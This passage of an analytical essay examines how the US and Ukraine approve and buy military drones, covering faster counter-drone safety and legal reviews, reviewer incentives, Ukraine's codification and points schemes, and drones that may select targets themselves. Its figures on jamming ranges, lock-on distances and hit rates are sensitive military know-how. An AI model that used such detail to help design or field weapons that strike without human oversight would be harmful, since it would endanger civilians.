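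The planned Autonomous Warfare Command would go furthest. Hegseth announced it on 30 September 2026, promising to "fuse procurement with operations" (Vincent, 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*). The command would move decisions and money closer to frontline units and have soldiers, engineers and companies adapt drones together. Owen West, on leave as DIU's director, and Max Strasiser, a Navy SEAL, lead Project Agincourt, the temporary team preparing the command. Vincent reports that they must discuss its acquisition powers with Congress by 31 December 2026.

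Bringing buyers and users together could strengthen some constraints, as it did with Brimstone's laser mode. But the same commander would state the need, buy the drone and order its use, and would have little reason to let an outsider judge whether it was ready. The command doesn't exist yet, so Congress can still decide who outside the command will see the test results.

### The counter-drone memos

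Replicator's second phase, announced in September 2024, covered weapons that shoot down or jam small drones. In August 2025 Hegseth transferred it to a new organisation, Joint Interagency Task Force 401, which reports to the Deputy Secretary, according to the founding memo in Small Wars Journal. The task force can approve up to $50 million for each initiative and has taken over research, development and testing in this field, according to MeriTalk. Its mandate comes up for review after 36 months. Defense-Aerospace's *Defense memo orders JIATF 401 under Army leadership* notes that the memo puts speed ahead of process, but that purchases still go through recognised decision points.

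Most counter-drone weapons are probably exempt from senior review as supervised defensive weapons, which makes their weapons safety and legal reviews more important. Hegseth's memorandum of 28 September 2026 speeds up those reviews and two technical approvals. The table draws on the Pentagon's announcement, reprinted in Newsroom America's *Pentagon Orders Faster Counter-Drone Approvals to Defend US Airspace* (2026).

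| Check | What changes | What stays |
|---|---|---|
| Permission to run software on military networks | One process for the whole department, taking days or weeks instead of months | The system must already have passed testing |
| Radio frequencies | Officials look for ways to approve requests faster | Users still need approval |
| Weapons safety review | No repeat for the same system, configuration and use | A new review if a material change creates a new risk |
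| Legal review | Generally complete within 10 days, with results shared | The 10 days start when lawyers have the necessary information |
| Refusal of a request | Written reasons go to the task force | Officials can still refuse |

Officials must also treat delay as an operational risk. If an office doesn't act on a request within 30 days, the requester notifies the defence secretary's office. Reviewers can give interim or conditional approval when tests support a finding that the risk is low or manageable. The memo does not change the rules on when troops may use these weapons, or permit anyone to break the law.

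The 10-day limit on legal reviews is somewhat flexible, because a lawyer who lacks data on where an interceptor's fragments land can argue that the 10 days have not started. This could protect a careful review, provided that superiors don't treat the request for data as a delay.

According to Vincent, the task force will keep a shared store of technical data, hazard assessments, approved safety measures and intelligence on threats. Sharing test results can greatly strengthen the evidence about a weapon's safety. Suppose ten bases each test the same interceptor 30 times without a dangerous failure. By the formula used for the invented munition, each base can be 95 per cent confident from its own tests only that the dangerous failure rate is below 9.5 per cent. Pooling all 300 trials lowers that limit to just under 1 per cent.

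The calculation assumes that the bases are alike. A jammer that causes no trouble in a desert may interfere with aircraft landing at an airport beside another base, and a falling interceptor is more dangerous over houses than over sand. The memo deals with this by limiting the reuse of safety reviews to the same "use case". If officials define that term broadly enough to count "defending a base" as one use case, a mistake in the first assessment could spread to every base that relies on that assessment.

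Hegseth issued a corrected version of the counter-drone guidance on 5 November. Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*, reports that officials must record any delay or denial as a "risk of inaction" and send the record to the task force. The services must also send completed legal reviews to the Pentagon's general counsel through the task force's legal adviser. The earlier version gave that role to a deputy general counsel for the new portfolio managers' programmes.

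The correction also removed a line about "a fielding review" that the deputy general counsel was to help coordinate. The line may have been cut only because it mentioned that post, since the changes, according to a footnote, removed references to it. The deletion does not cancel any review that another rule requires, but the memo no longer mentions a fielding review or assigns anyone to coordinate it. The Pentagon did not answer Vincent's questions about the reason for the change.

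The task force buys counter-drone weapons, controls much of their testing, holds the shared safety data, receives the records of refusals and passes on the legal opinions. Combining these roles should prevent much duplicated work, but it also gives an organisation whose success depends on getting weapons out quickly control over much of the evidence against them. The task force's legal adviser has no stated power to change a legal opinion, and the general counsel still receives it.

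In April 2026 the Pentagon's inspector general announced an evaluation of how the services were following the task force's guidance on testing, buying and using counter-drone systems. In June the office changed the subject of the evaluation to whether the systems work together, according to the DoD Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of the Interoperability of DoW Counter-Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2026).

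Aviation safety has moved the other way. *US agencies form 'whole-of-government' pact to counter drone threats* (Singsit, 2026) reports that five departments agreed in November 2026 on a common process for evaluating counter-drone technology before deployment. They include the Transportation Department, which oversees the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Newsroom America's *Five Federal Agencies Expand Counter-Drone Effort to Protect U.S. Airspace* (2026) adds that the government has already completed a safety assessment of the Pentagon's high-energy laser. The FAA answers to the transportation secretary, so a Pentagon deadline puts less pressure on it. The public descriptions don't make clear whether the FAA can block a weapon.

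### What a reviewer has to lose

Before the memos, a reviewer risked little by delaying approval. If he approved an interceptor that later hit an airliner, investigators would trace the approval to him, but people would blame the enemy if a drone attacked the base during an extra month of tests he had requested. Hegseth had good reason to think this system would make reviewers too cautious.

In a simple model, putting delays on the record makes a reviewer who thinks only of his career more willing to approve a risky weapon. Let *p* be the chance that the weapon causes a serious accident, *A* the damage to his career if it does and people blame him, and *D* the damage to his career from a recorded delay. He approves the weapon when *pA* is less than *D*, or when *p* is below *D*/*A*. If delay does him no harm, he waits for near-perfect evidence of safety. If a recorded delay hurts him one-twentieth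 as much as an accident, he approves any weapon with an accident risk below 5 per cent.

Accidents may also happen years later, after the reviewer has moved to another job. If the chance that anyone traces the accident to him is only one in two, the expected damage halves and his threshold doubles to 10 per cent.

Real reviewers also care about doing their jobs well and about the people who could get hurt. But in the model, raising *D* does not by itself lead to the right decisions, because the right threshold depends on how likely an attack is while the base waits and how many people an accident could kill. A recorded delay may look equally bad whether drones appear over the base every night or have never appeared there.

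The 30-day limit could also affect how much evidence a reviewer collects. A reviewer who wanted 299 error-free trials at ten a day would need 30 days of firing, plus time for preparation and analysis. He could give conditional approval after 60 trials and let the rest continue, which might be sensible for a net that catches drones over an empty field. He could also ask for fewer trials from the start to avoid a report to the secretary's office, and a list of delays would not show that he had done so.

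The requirement to explain a refusal in writing helps in one respect, because it lets the reviewer record a specific hazard and makes it harder for a superior to claim later that nobody knew. Approvals also leave some record, since the system-safety standard requires a suitably senior official to accept any serious remaining risk. But the announced rules send only refusals to the task force. The task force could tell from a count of those reports which offices are slow, but not which ones approve unsafe weapons.

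Hegseth could balance this by having reviewers record the risk of acting as well as the risk of waiting. Each approval would state the expected failure rate, the number of trials it is based on and the conditions in which it holds. The task force could then compare the expected rate with the actual rate in service, and identify reviewers whose approved weapons failed far more often than predicted as easily as those who took six months to answer.

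### The case for speed and the problem of immature technology

Delay can get people killed. In January 2026 the DoD Office of Inspector General warned in *Immediate Attention Required to Protect DoD Covered Assets Against Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2026) that American bases needed immediate attention to protect them against drones. A base without a working jammer stays exposed while an office repeats a review that another service has already done. The task force's spokesman told Vincent that it would not accept "a slow-moving bureaucracy when faced with a fast-moving threat".

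The best American precedent is the MRAP, a vehicle with armour against roadside bombs. In 2007 Defense Secretary Robert Gates made it the Pentagon's top purchase, although no senior official supported him. Troops in MRAPs suffered about 75 per cent fewer casualties than troops in the lighter Humvees, according to figures Hicks and Sherman cite. The Pentagon produced, tested and fielded the vehicles in overlapping stages, so the programme took risks that a normal one would not. More complete testing before the first deliveries would probably have led to more deaths.

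Joint Interagency Task Force 401 makes a similar case for its own work in *Joint Interagency Task Force Marks 6 Months* (2026), arguing that speed and accountability can coexist and pointing to faster deliveries. Those deliveries are evidence of speed but not of accountability, for which the evidence would include how many weapons reviewers sent back and what they found wrong with them.

GAO credited the success of the MRAP, an armoured truck, partly to its use of proven technologies and commercially available products, an advantage that many autonomous weapons lack. The 18 of 40 middle-tier programmes that GAO criticised in July 2026 started without that advantage, and 9 programmes with several immature technologies have made little progress in maturing them since 2018. The middle-tier route now includes 23 of the department's most expensive programmes, at a planned cost of at least $49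 billion.

These are large programmes, many of them for satellites, missiles and aircraft, so the figures can't be applied directly to a drone that costs as much as a car. Replicator's organisers also took a better approach by looking for systems that were nearly ready. But they still missed their quantity target, and a cheap drone with an old airframe can have very new software.

GAO recommends that programmes on fast routes start with mature technology or develop the immature parts separately, which does not require the Pentagon to slow down. The Pentagon agreed, but its November 2025 strategy suggests that technology assessments for rapid prototypes could cover only whether the parts work together. That is reasonable if somebody has already shown that each part works. For software that selects targets, showing this means testing it against decoys, bad weather and civilian traffic before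 connecting it to a warhead.

If the army followed GAO's advice with the invented munition, it would first field the lock-on design, in which an operator chooses each tank. Engineers could keep developing the search design's software separately, and the army could add it once the trials supported it and the senior officials had approved it.

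## Ukraine: approving and buying drones during a war

Ukraine has followed roughly that order with real weapons. Its forces use drones that finish an attack on a target the pilot has picked, and several Ukrainian companies are working on drones that would find targets themselves. Some American programmes take Ukraine's system for buying drones as a model, because it can move in days while the Pentagon's takes months or years. Ukraine's system also leaves the specification and much of the testing to the companies.

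### From two years to ten days

Ukraine's Ministry of Defence has to approve a new weapon for use and give it a NATO stock number, a process known as codification, before the state budget can pay for it. According to Egypt Independent's *Ukraine’s army says its drone approval process has been streamlined*, Oleksii Reznikov, then defence minister, said approving one or two drones used to take up to two years. The ministry cut the time to 20 days in November 2023 and to 10 days in May 2024.

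The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Only five documents* lists what a company has to submit: a letter describing the weapon, a test programme, a test report, draft technical specifications and the working design documents. A commission reads them and either recommends approval or has the company correct them. The 10 days cover only this paperwork. The company must build and test the drone first. If it can't do the tests itself, it can ask the ministry to run them on a military range, which may take longer.

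The commission can therefore refuse a weapon, but it usually bases its decision on evidence the company has produced. The test report has to confirm every characteristic the company declares, such as a range of 20 kilometres. But the five documents don't require the company to measure how often the software locks on to an ambulance unless it declares a figure for this.

The documents don't include a legal opinion either. Ukraine is a party to Additional Protocol I, so Article 36 requires it to review new weapons. Military lawyers may do this review elsewhere, but it isn't in the published procedure.

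Amendments of 2 March 2026 gave manufacturers still more responsibility. The date comes from World Law Group's *Ukraine Simplifies the Codification of Military Products* (2026), and the last three rows of the table come from the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ministry of Defence streamlines weapons codification*.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Time to approve a drone | Up to two years for one or two models | 20 days from November 2023, then 10 days from May 2024 |
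| Drone models approved | About 60 in all of 2023 | More than 70 in the first half of 2024 |
| Need for the weapon | A state customer had to confirm it | No confirmation required |
| Technical specification | The state customer had to approve it | The manufacturer approves it |
| Quality of drones at purchase | Further state oversight | The manufacturer's certificate is enough |

In Ukraine, a drone can now be approved without anyone in government agreeing to its specification. For ATLAS, by contrast, the US Army wrote the speed requirement and could have written one about the operator. Ukraine's ministry can still put requirements into its own contracts, and the manufacturer bears full responsibility for quality. The ministry had good reason to relax its control. The country had 7 drone makers when the full-scale invasion began and now has more than 500, and officials could hardly have specified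 in advance everything those companies might invent.

The approval figures for 2023 and 2024 come from UNN (2024), a Ukrainian news agency. The pace has since risen sharply. In 2026 the ministry had approved 1,000 weapons and other equipment by June, 892 of them Ukrainian, according to Sud.ua's *1000 New Weapon Samples in 2026* (2026). That is about six a day, including weekends. The ministry says they all passed tests in difficult conditions, but at that rate the commission can't spend long on any one report.

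### Brave1 and the points scheme

Brave1 is a government body that gives grants to defence start-ups, organises trials and runs an online catalogue, Brave1 Market. Militarnyi's *100 Ukrainian-Made Ground Drones Tested at Brave1 Training Ground* quotes Mykhailo Fedorov, the minister behind much of this system, calling a demonstration in near-combat conditions "a mandatory stage in the life of a development". According to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine, eight manufacturers flew attack drones up to 25 km under jamming in a more recent trial, and only some of the drones completed all the tests.

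A drone can then reach the front by three routes. The ministry can buy it centrally. Of the drone types it approved in 2024, 41 per cent had a first contract within three months, according to the ministry's *The Ministry of Defence expedites the procurement process*. A unit can also choose a drone from the catalogue and buy it directly from the manufacturer with its own money.

The third route is a points scheme, usually called ePoints. Units earn points for each Russian soldier they kill or incapacitate and for each weapon or vehicle they destroy. They enter each claim in Delta, the forces' battlefield information system, and Brave1 verifies it. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that each claim needs at least two pieces of supporting evidence. Units then spend their points on equipment through Brave1 Market. The 3rd Assault Brigade placed the first such order and had its equipment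 at the front six days later, according to Digital State UA's *Ukraine's Brave1 Market*.

More than 400 units ordered over 500,000 drones this way in less than a year, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Over 500,000 drones ordered by the military through Brave1 Market*. These orders show directly what units need, so no headquarters has to turn a complaint from the front into a statement of need. A company can also see within days which of its products soldiers want.

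According to dev.ua, points can also buy drones that have never gone through codification, but only if they are FPV (first-person view) drones, which a pilot flies by watching video from the drone's camera. This is an exemption in the same sense as those in Directive 3000.09. It could be a very large one, because Ukrainian companies made more than 1.5 million FPV drones in 2024, about three-quarters of the country's drone production. Nobody has published how many of the drones bought with points were uncodified.

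Some weapons are also completed only after purchase. Ukrainian companies sell targeting software as a separate module, a computer often no bigger than a bar of soap, and units can now exchange points for components as well as finished drones, according to Censor.net's *Army of Drones.Bonus*. A technician could fit an approved module to an approved drone when no one has tested the two together. The combination matters, since one manufacturer needs several weeks to adapt its module to each new type of drone.

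### Why jamming creates a demand for autonomy

Russian forces often protect a tank or gun with portable jammers that block radio signals within 200 to 300 metres, according to CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a study based on dozens of interviews. A drone flying at 100 km/h covers the last 300 metres in about 11 seconds, and an ordinary FPV pilot loses control during that time, just when the drone needs the most precise steering.

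Terminal guidance means software flies this last stretch. The pilot steers the drone to within sight of the target, selects it in an enlarged part of the picture and flips a switch. The software draws a box around the target, follows it from one video frame to the next and steers the drone into it. One Ukrainian company, The Fourth Law, makes a module for this that costs $50 to $100.

A pilot who locks on from 500 metres at the same speed has 18 seconds until impact. The radio works for the first 7 seconds, and with the common VGI-9 module the pilot can make small corrections to the aim during that time. Nobody can correct the attack or call it off in the last 11 seconds. The pilot still decides what to attack, so the drone is semi-autonomous under the US definition, like the hypothetical lock-on munition. Janes also describes Ukrainian drones that attack targets an operator has typically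 selected beforehand.

Terminal guidance works only if the pilot can lock the drone on to its target from outside the jammed area. CSIS puts the lock-on distance at about 1 km on average in combat and 2 km in ideal conditions. That is enough against a portable jammer with a range of 300 metres. But Russia also has large jammers that cover much wider areas, and if their range exceeds the lock-on distance, the link fails before the pilot can lock on.

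A company then has to change the specification. It can make the drone search for targets by itself. CSIS describes a module called ZIR that can receive a mission to find and attack targets inside a marked zone without radio contact, which is almost exactly what the invented search munition does. Or the company can look for a way to keep the pilot involved. The VGI-9 has a cruise mode that holds height, speed and direction through a jammed zone, so that the pilot can take over again on the far side.

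Russia connected drones to their pilots with fibre-optic cable, a simpler solution that jammers can't affect. Vitaliy Goncharuk, former chair of Ukraine's Artificial Intelligence Committee, told Euromaidan Press (2025) that this had proved far more effective than AI. A cable also keeps the pilot in control until impact. Jamming therefore creates demand for drones that can still hit their targets when the radio link fails, but autonomy is only one way to meet that demand.

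### Hit rates and who measured them

CSIS reports that autonomous navigation raises the success rate of drone strikes from around 10–20 per cent to around 70–80 per cent. If the attempts are independent, a unit needs 15 drones for a 90 per cent chance of at least one hit at a 15 per cent success rate, but only 2 at 75 per cent, which would be a large gain for an army short of soldiers and drones.

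The figures come from interviews rather than a trial. Several of the soldiers and companies interviewed agreed on them, but some of the companies sell the software. The comparison also depends on the pilot's skill. Operators told CSIS that highly skilled pilots succeed 30 to 50 per cent of the time without the software. A "hit" can mean a strike on or near a tank, which may not destroy it. An operator called Bohdan told Euromaidan Press that AI targeting, which his unit had tried, was "still raw, unfinished tech" and did badly against vehicles moving over rough ground.

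Ukraine's first large trial of terminal guidance under a single scenario tested that weakness. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ministry of Defence and Brave1 conduct large-scale testing of drones* reports that seven companies each had up to three attempts to hit a moving, lightly armoured vehicle. The drone flew 2 km and had to lock on from at least 500 metres, after which the pilot let go of the controls. Companies needed two hits to pass. Six passed, and the ministry recommended their products for purchase.

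A module with a true hit rate of *p* passes such a test with probability 3*p*² − 2*p*³.

| True hit rate | Chance of passing |
|---|---|
| 25 per cent | 16 per cent |
| 50 per cent | 50 per cent |
| 75 per cent | 84 per cent |
| 90 per cent | 97 per cent |

If all seven modules hit only half the time, six or more would pass in about 6 per cent of such trials, so the group as a whole probably hits more often than that. The trial is much weaker evidence about any one product. After two hits from three attempts, we can be 90 per cent confident only that a product's true hit rate is above about 20 per cent.

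The published scenario, like the German trials, includes no buses, ambulances or friendly trucks. Because there is only one vehicle to choose from, software that picked its own target would do as well as software that waited for the pilot to pick one.

Ukrainian forces are quickly expanding their use of this technology. In 2024 they began buying 10,000 drones with AI functions, about half a per cent of that year's production. The ministry reports that successful strikes with AI guidance have increased tenfold since the start of 2026, though it gives no starting figure. More than 200 companies now make AI drones, according to LB.ua's *Brave1 explains how it tests drone auto-targeting on moving ground targets* (2026).

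### Weapons that select their own targets

CSIS found no fully autonomous weapons in regular use in Ukraine by early 2025. Kateryna Bondar, a former adviser to the Ukrainian government who wrote the CSIS analysis, told Nover the same in *In Ukraine’s AI-enabled war against Russia, humans still call the shots*, but added "at least not yet".

The best-known claim to the contrary concerns one attack near Bakhmut in 2024. UNITED24 Media's *Should Ukraine Have to Justify Its Use of Battlefield AI?* repeats drone engineer Alexander Kokhanovskyy's account to New Scientist. Ten quadcopters flew towards Russian positions with no radio or video link, set to attack whatever they recognised. "Everything it sees will be killed," he said. Pilots later checked the area with other drones and found that the attack had hit a couple of soldiers and a truck.

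If this happened as he describes, the ten drones were autonomous weapons under the US definition, and people controlled them only by choosing the place, time and programming. But the account comes from one man in the drone industry and leaves most of the drones unaccounted for. Without video, nobody could know which targets they had selected.

On 6 July 2026 a Russian Molniya drone hit a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia and killed three people. An analysis of the wreckage showed that the drone had chosen its target by itself, according to LB.ua's *Спинити розвиток вже неможливо* (2026). *A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three* (Katola, 2026) reports that Ukrainian investigators recovered an Nvidia Jetson Orin computer and unencrypted object-recognition code.

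This is better evidence than a statement about an enemy's weapon, because investigators had the drone's software. The computer proves little by itself, because a German reconnaissance drone that Ukraine uses has the same model of computer to process images. The code can show what the drone could recognise and attack. To be sure that no pilot picked the petrol station, outsiders would also need to know whether the drone had a working video link.

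Ukrainian units have drones that may be able to do something similar. Soldiers of the Khartiia brigade said the Bumblebee, made by former Google chief Eric Schmidt's company Swift Beat, can work with or without a pilot. It is unclear from their description whether, without a pilot, the software finishes an attack that a person has started or starts one itself.

### What can still stop a drone

Pilots are probably the most effective check on drones that don't work. Skydio, an American company, sent Ukraine its X2 drone, which Russian jamming easily disrupted, and its reputation among the troops suffered. Its engineers then made more than 30 visits to Ukraine and developed a successor that copes much better with jamming. The points scheme makes it easier for pilots to reject a drone, since a unit that dislikes one can spend its points on a rival. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported that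 Brave1 also planned to let soldiers rate products in its catalogue that year.

But pilots reject a drone for the faults they notice. They see at once when it misses a tank, but they may never find out if it loses its link and hits a farmer's van two kilometres away. Rejection by pilots therefore becomes a weaker check as weapons do more without a link.

The points scheme requires evidence, which may slightly discourage fully autonomous attacks. A drone that sends back no video earns no points unless another drone films the result, so a unit has a reason to keep watching. This is a side effect of preventing fraud, and a unit with a spare reconnaissance drone can easily get round it.

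Ukraine's official policy is that a person decides. UNITED24 Media reports that the ministry's current rules prohibit fully autonomous operation and require people to verify targets in the final stages. Danylo Tsvok, who heads the ministry's AI centre, says Ukraine isn't building fully autonomous weapons, according to Euromaidan Press. In a statement to the United Nations, Ukraine listed the emergence of such weapons among the main risks of military AI. It has also signed an American-led political declaration on responsible military AI, according to Ukrinform's *Ukraine among world leaders in battlefield tech development, testing*.

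These commitments are hard to test. CSIS found that Ukraine has no legal or policy definition of autonomy or of autonomous weapons, and UNITED24 Media adds that there is no official framework for deploying them. A manufacturer who wants to obey the rule therefore has to guess what "fully autonomous" covers. A requirement that the drone not attack until a pilot has marked the target would be much clearer, and the September trial could have tested it by checking whether the drone held off when the pilot marked no target.

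Andrew Hoskins, a professor at the University of Edinburgh, thinks the human role is largely an illusion, because people under pressure defer to the machine's speed and authority. This argument applies better to software that proposes targets than to a pilot who finds a truck on a screen and locks on to it, but it will apply more as modules begin to find targets. Hoskins also expects a country fighting for its survival to use "whatever means possible".

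The law of war still binds every pilot and commander, whatever the approval papers contain. Most of the fighting is on Ukrainian territory, so the civilians at risk are usually fellow Ukrainians, which gives pilots and commanders another strong reason to be careful.

### Combat as a test

Ukrainian officials argue that the war is the best test of a drone. Andrii Hrytseniuk, the head of Brave1, told foreign companies that they needn't wait months for permits in Ukraine and would get almost instant feedback from military and technical experts (UNITED24 Media, 2025). According to Korabelov.info's *Next-generation Ukrainian FPV drones strike targets at 25 km despite electronic warfare*, 80 per cent of the funding goes to products already proven in battle.

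They are right about much of this. No test range has an enemy who changes his jamming every few weeks and tries to kill the pilot. Heavy use exposes faults that a small test can miss, such as Patriot's false tracks. Delays also get people killed, as happened to American troops before they got the MRAP.

But the points scheme collects hits, and a test also needs a record of failures. Suppose units launch 1,000 drones with one module and score 400 hits, then launch 300 with another and score 240. The second module is twice as reliable, but the log shows more hits for the first. Some units may count their launches, and companies certainly hear complaints, but the published descriptions of the scheme mention only confirmed hits.

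Harm to civilians is even less likely to enter the record. A unit has no reason to submit a video of a drone hitting a bus, and rejecting a claim is not the same as investigating it. The scheme could also unintentionally reward the wrong design. For example, suppose two modules are each launched 100 times. One locks on readily and hits 66 military targets and 4 civilian vehicles. The other has a higher threshold for locking on and hits 60 military targets and no civilians. The first earns more points, so a unit that looks only at its score will order more of that module. The company that built the second will then lower the threshold or lose sales.

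Hrytseniuk sums up the scheme as "The more you destroy, the more you receive." The ministry now also awards points for reconnaissance and work by ground robots, and has added an innovation multiplier, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine. If the multiplier covers AI guidance, units will earn extra points for using more autonomy before anyone has measured how often the guidance picks the wrong target.

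President Zelenskyy dismissed Fedorov, who had since become defence minister, in July 2026, and parliament appointed Yevhenii Khmara to replace him in August, according to Gwara Media. Khmara could fix part of the problem with existing tools. Brave1 could award a few points for every launch a unit logs, whatever the drone hit, and deduct points for strikes on civilian objects. Units would then have a reason to report misses, but still very little reason to report a strike that might put one of their pilots on trial.
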